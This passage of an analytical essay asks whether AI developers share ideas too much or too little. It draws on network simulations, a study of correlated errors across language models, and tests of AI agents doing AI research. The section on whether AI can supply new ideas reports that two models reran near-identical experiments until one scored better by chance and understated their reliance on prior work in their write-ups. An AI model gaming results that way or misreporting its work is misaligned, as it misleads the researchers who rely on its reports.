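Later simulations used versions of the same task. They test how much the result depends on who is connected to whom, but not whether real technology has two paths that somebody must join. Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, found that full connection slowed the decisive combination by about 65 per cent when each discovery went at once to all of a person's contacts, but by only 3 per cent when it went to one contact at a time. The networks with the most separate clusters also took longest to spread the final product in larger populations.

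Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, again found that less connected networks reached the combination sooner, whatever their size. But these networks also had larger gaps between their best and worst members when the breakthrough came. The gaps closed as the discovery spread. In Hanson's account of history, by contrast, better sharing brought both faster growth and smaller leads.

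### Which kind of group AI developers resemble

Publishing a paper is like sharing a discovery with everyone at once, while an engineer who changes jobs takes knowledge to one company at a time. If the simulations by Cantor and colleagues apply here, publication is more likely than job changes to make every developer follow the same path.

Secrecy and the lag of several months between developers should preserve some variety. Derex and Boyd point out that separation matters only if groups make discoveries faster than discoveries travel between them. In a slow field, companies three months apart would hardly diverge. If AI speeds up research so that a company makes ten advances in those three months, the same lag could allow rivals to develop in quite different directions.

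But most developers already use the transformer and train it in broadly similar ways, so they may be like the three pairs that chose the same path before they met. Keeping secrets from each other now would not give them a second path to combine with the first.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict, which makes them less useful for checking each other. If five models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, at least three will be wrong together on about 6 per cent. If they always fail on the same questions, all five will be wrong together on 20 per cent, and the extra models won't catch any errors.

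Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They gave 38 models from 20 providers the same 100 open-ended prompts and used file-compression software to compare the answers. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. To control for length and the mix of characters, they repeated the comparison after scrambling each answer.

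They then tested the models on ten sets of questions with known answers. Pairs of models whose writing had less in common shared fewer wrong answers, even after allowing for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten sets.

Choosing models for variety helped a little. When teams of five models voted, the most varied teams gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for other teams of similar ability.

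Tieman and Markou suspect that the models are alike because developers use similar data, designs and training methods, and possibly because they distil each other's models. They did not test these explanations, so Galton's problem applies here too. The results also concern exam-style questions, and two models that misread the same physics problem may still suggest different experiments.

### Whether AI can supply new ideas

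If AIs do more of the research, variety will depend partly on whether they can find methods not already in the literature. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a language model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

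Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and in their write-ups they understated how much they drew on earlier work.

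This looks like too much reliance on existing solutions, but the models also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training and still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a related test by cutting off its agents' internet access. In earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they paid too much attention to changes that other people had already proposed. Without internet access, the agents still produced no fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of the best results resembled published ones. However, they could still use what they had learned in training.

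Both tests come from one field. Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human help, so AIs can produce important new ideas, at least in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. People still supply some of the variety. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

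Progress also doesn't depend on a steady supply of new parts. US inventors kept producing patents for more than a century after new codes became rare. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a November 2026 study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. If developers are too alike, that has not yet stopped them from speeding up. But the fully connected groups in Montpellier also led at first, and Gilestro's constantly merging models did well before they collapsed, so rapid progress now doesn't rule out a later plateau.

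### Measuring whether exchange is too high or too low

Several measurements could help to show which problem AI research has.

| Measurement | Sign of too much exchange | Sign of too little |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches still in use a year after one succeeds | Nearly everyone has switched to the successful one | Many persist, including some that rivals have shown to be inferior |
| Neglected designs given as much computing and tuning as the standard one | Some match or beat it | They do clearly worse |
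| New methods that combine ideas from several developers | Few, because the ideas are nearly identical | Few, although the ideas differ |
| Separate teams solving the same problem | They use the same method | They spend heavily to repeat work that one of them could have shared |

The second row would be especially informative, since a design can look inferior only because nobody has spent much on it. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) thinks the open literature on later stages of training has "a lot of empty space" where important ideas should be. That is one researcher's judgement, and closed companies may have developed some of those ideas privately.

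Shared errors are also worth tracking, but only among models of similar accuracy and on questions with reliable answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and their agreement will count as a shared error.

All these measurements would leave cause and effect uncertain, since developers choose what to share. To test cause and effect better, researchers could give many teams of AI agents the same research problem and computing budget, and randomly assign each team to share every result, share occasionally or never share. They would need to run the teams well past the first successes, because the Montpellier groups that copied most were ahead only until about halfway through.
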